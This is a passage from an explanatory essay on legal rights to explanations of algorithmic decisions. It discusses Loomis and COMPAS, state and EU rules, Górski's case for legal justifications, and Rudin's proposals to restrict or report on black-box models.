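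Another federal rule, adopted at the end of 2023, required developers of certified health-record software to make 31 facts available to hospitals about each predictive model they supplied, including its purpose, the data used to train it and how well it performed in tests. The rule allowed black boxes, since a developer could report all of this without revealing a formula. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

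For a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model, such information could have been more useful than an explanation of each alert, because it might have revealed the problem with the model's definition of sepsis. If disclosure is voluntary, a hospital can still demand this information in its contract, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

### Sentencing and state laws

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS when sentencing. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who mentioned his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that the secrecy of the formula violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge the scores' scientific validity. The court disagreed because Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used for the scores, and because the judge had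 other reasons for the sentence.

But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports to judges must also carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its calculation secret and that some studies have raised doubts about whether the scores treat minority offenders fairly. A defendant in Wisconsin is therefore entitled to check the inputs and to have the judge warned, but not to an explanation of the score.

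Górski takes the case to show that courts may accept an unexplained system when there is a separate rationale for the decision. That is reasonable if the rationale would have led to the same sentence without the score, but this is hard to know. Checking the inputs is also less useful without the formula, as Glenn Rodríguez found.

A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate pretrial risk scores. It also entitles a defendant to see all the calculations and data behind his own score, and the builder can't use trade secrecy to withhold them in a criminal case. A post-hoc explanation would not satisfy this law. The law addresses secrecy more than complexity, because even a very complex model might comply if its owner disclosed everything.

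Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, is closer to the European approach. When profiling contributes to certain important decisions, a person can ask for the reason and, if feasible, what she could have done to get a different result. A counterfactual would fit the second request well. She can also have wrong data corrected and the decision reconsidered. But the law has exemptions, including for much of the data that banks hold under federal privacy law, so many borrowers can't use it.

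The table compares the rules by what they require and whether a post-hoc explanation would be enough.

| Rule | Who is owed what | Would a post-hoc explanation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to automated decisions: the procedure and principles actually applied | A counterfactual might be, along with the data used; an unfaithful attribution would not |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Borrowers: a clear explanation and a human review | Probably for the explanation, but not for the review |
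| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations and their staff: the means to interpret and oversee a system | Probably, if staff can use it properly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions: the system's role and the decision's main elements | It may not even be necessary |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refused applicants: specific, principal reasons | Only if the reasons are accurate |
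| FDA exemption | Health professionals: a basis they can review | Doubtful for a feature attribution alone |
| *Loomis* | Defendants: access to the inputs, and warnings to the judge | The court required no explanation of the score |
| Idaho's pretrial law | Defendants and the public: calculations and data | No |
| Minnesota's privacy law | People subject to profiling: the reason and, if feasible, what would change the result | A counterfactual probably would be |

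### Górski's case for legal justification

Górski thinks that technical explanations are the wrong way to satisfy these laws. Developers created methods such as LIME and SHAP largely for people who build models, and borrowers often can't use the results. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, even lawyers were unsure what to make of text with the most influential passages highlighted, because they were used to working with facts and arguments. A bank could therefore formally comply with the law by sending customers charts that they don't understand.

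Górski wants lenders to give a justification instead. It would set out the facts of the case and the relevant laws and contract terms, and show how they lead to the decision. Górski compares this to a court judgment, in which a judge must give legal reasons but isn't expected to describe what happened in her mind or brain. A Polish court that consults an expert can't justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. A bank that consults a credit agency shouldn't be able to justify its decision that way either.

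For example, a lender might write to an applicant that its published policy limits repayments to 40% of income and that this loan would raise hers to 46%. She could then check the figures, dispute the policy or ask for a smaller loan. This explanation is much more useful to her than a Shapley value of −0.3 for her income.

But a good justification can hide the real cause of a decision. Suppose a black box refused the applicant mainly because of her neighbourhood, and an employee then noticed that her repayments were slightly above the limit. If the bank often ignores the limit for people in richer areas, a letter citing it would be legally persuasive but seriously misleading. Górski criticises technical explanations for not always matching the model, but a justification written afterwards has the same weakness. Górski also suggests that language models could draft justifications using expert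 rules. Because such models often leave out what influenced their own answers, a bank would have to check the drafts against its scoring model.

The CJEU's requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" also makes it risky to replace technical explanations completely. A lender could satisfy both demands by making the policy part of the model. If an interpretable score deducts points for repayments above 40% of income, the lender can show that the rule affected the result and explain why it has that rule. Górski reports that banks already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, although they use the models' interpretability mainly for internal work, not to inform customers.

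### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin objected in 2018 that a right to an explanation doesn't require the explanation to be accurate or complete. The European judgment of 2025 partly addresses this objection, but a company may still choose a black box and explain it. Rudin made two proposals that would regulate that choice. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would let organisations use a black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

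The ban would be difficult to enforce because someone has to find the interpretable model. If the seller does the search, it has a reason to do it badly. It could train one crude decision tree, show that the tree predicts poorly and declare that no alternative exists. Billa and colleagues found that no interpretable method is consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so an honest search has to try several. Optimisation is only a limited help. CORELS can prove that it has found the best rule list, but the proof does not cover additive models or scoring systems.

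A regulator could instead let outsiders search for an interpretable model, as FICO did when it released loan records for a contest. This would work well for data that can be made anonymous. Hospitals and courts often can't publish their records, but they could let approved researchers use them on secure computers. The regulator would also have to decide which models count as interpretable. Otherwise, a seller could object that a model with 80 rules is no easier to read than its own product.

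Under American employment law, if a hiring practice excludes a disproportionate number of people from a protected group, an employer can lose a discrimination case by refusing a less discriminatory practice that would serve its needs. But the person complaining has to identify the alternative. If the same rule applied to risk scores, prisoners and refused borrowers would have to find the alternative, and they have neither the data nor the money to do it. Rudin's approach would sensibly give the task to the organisation that wants to use the black box.

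The law would also need to define equal performance, and one measure may not be enough. In the loan comparison by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than logistic regression but estimated the overall default rate less accurately. The measure should therefore reflect how the organisation uses the output.

Small test samples create another problem. A measured accuracy usually falls within this distance of the true figure:

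margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of test cases)

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with 500 test cases and half a point with the 21,574 kidneys in the study by Pollack and colleagues. With only 500 cases, a regulator could easily have missed the black box's 1.3-point lead in that study, or found it behind. The regulator would need to set a minimum sample and state in advance how large a gap counts as equal. The ban would apply to the black box in the kidney study if the regulator allowed a gap of two points, but not if it allowed only one.

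The ban would also apply to simple formulas kept as trade secrets, because Rudin counts them as black boxes. A company therefore couldn't comply by replacing its neural network with a secret points system. It would have to reveal the system to the people who use it, and competitors could then copy it. The procedure from CK's case, in which a company shows secret information only to a court or regulator, would protect the company but leave users with a model they can't read.

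The reporting duty is easier to enforce. A company could publish accuracy figures for its black box and for an interpretable model without revealing either formula, and a buyer could decide whether the difference justified the black box. The seller could still cheat by not searching hard for a good interpretable model, so the report should name the methods the seller tried and the data used to test them. An auditor could then repeat a sample of the tests. Even an imperfect report would help a hospital, which could ask why a seller had tried one decision tree and no additive models. It would help a refused borrower much less, because lenders could lawfully keep using a black box after reporting that an interpretable model was just as good.

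None of the European or American rules described here includes either proposal. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report the accuracy of their own systems, but not of interpretable alternatives. France has gone further for fully automated decisions by public authorities. In 2018 its Constitutional Council held that authorities may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. They must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm processed her case. The ruling could exclude some black boxes that Rudin's ban would allow because they are more accurate than any interpretable model. But it doesn't cover an official who uses a black box for advice.
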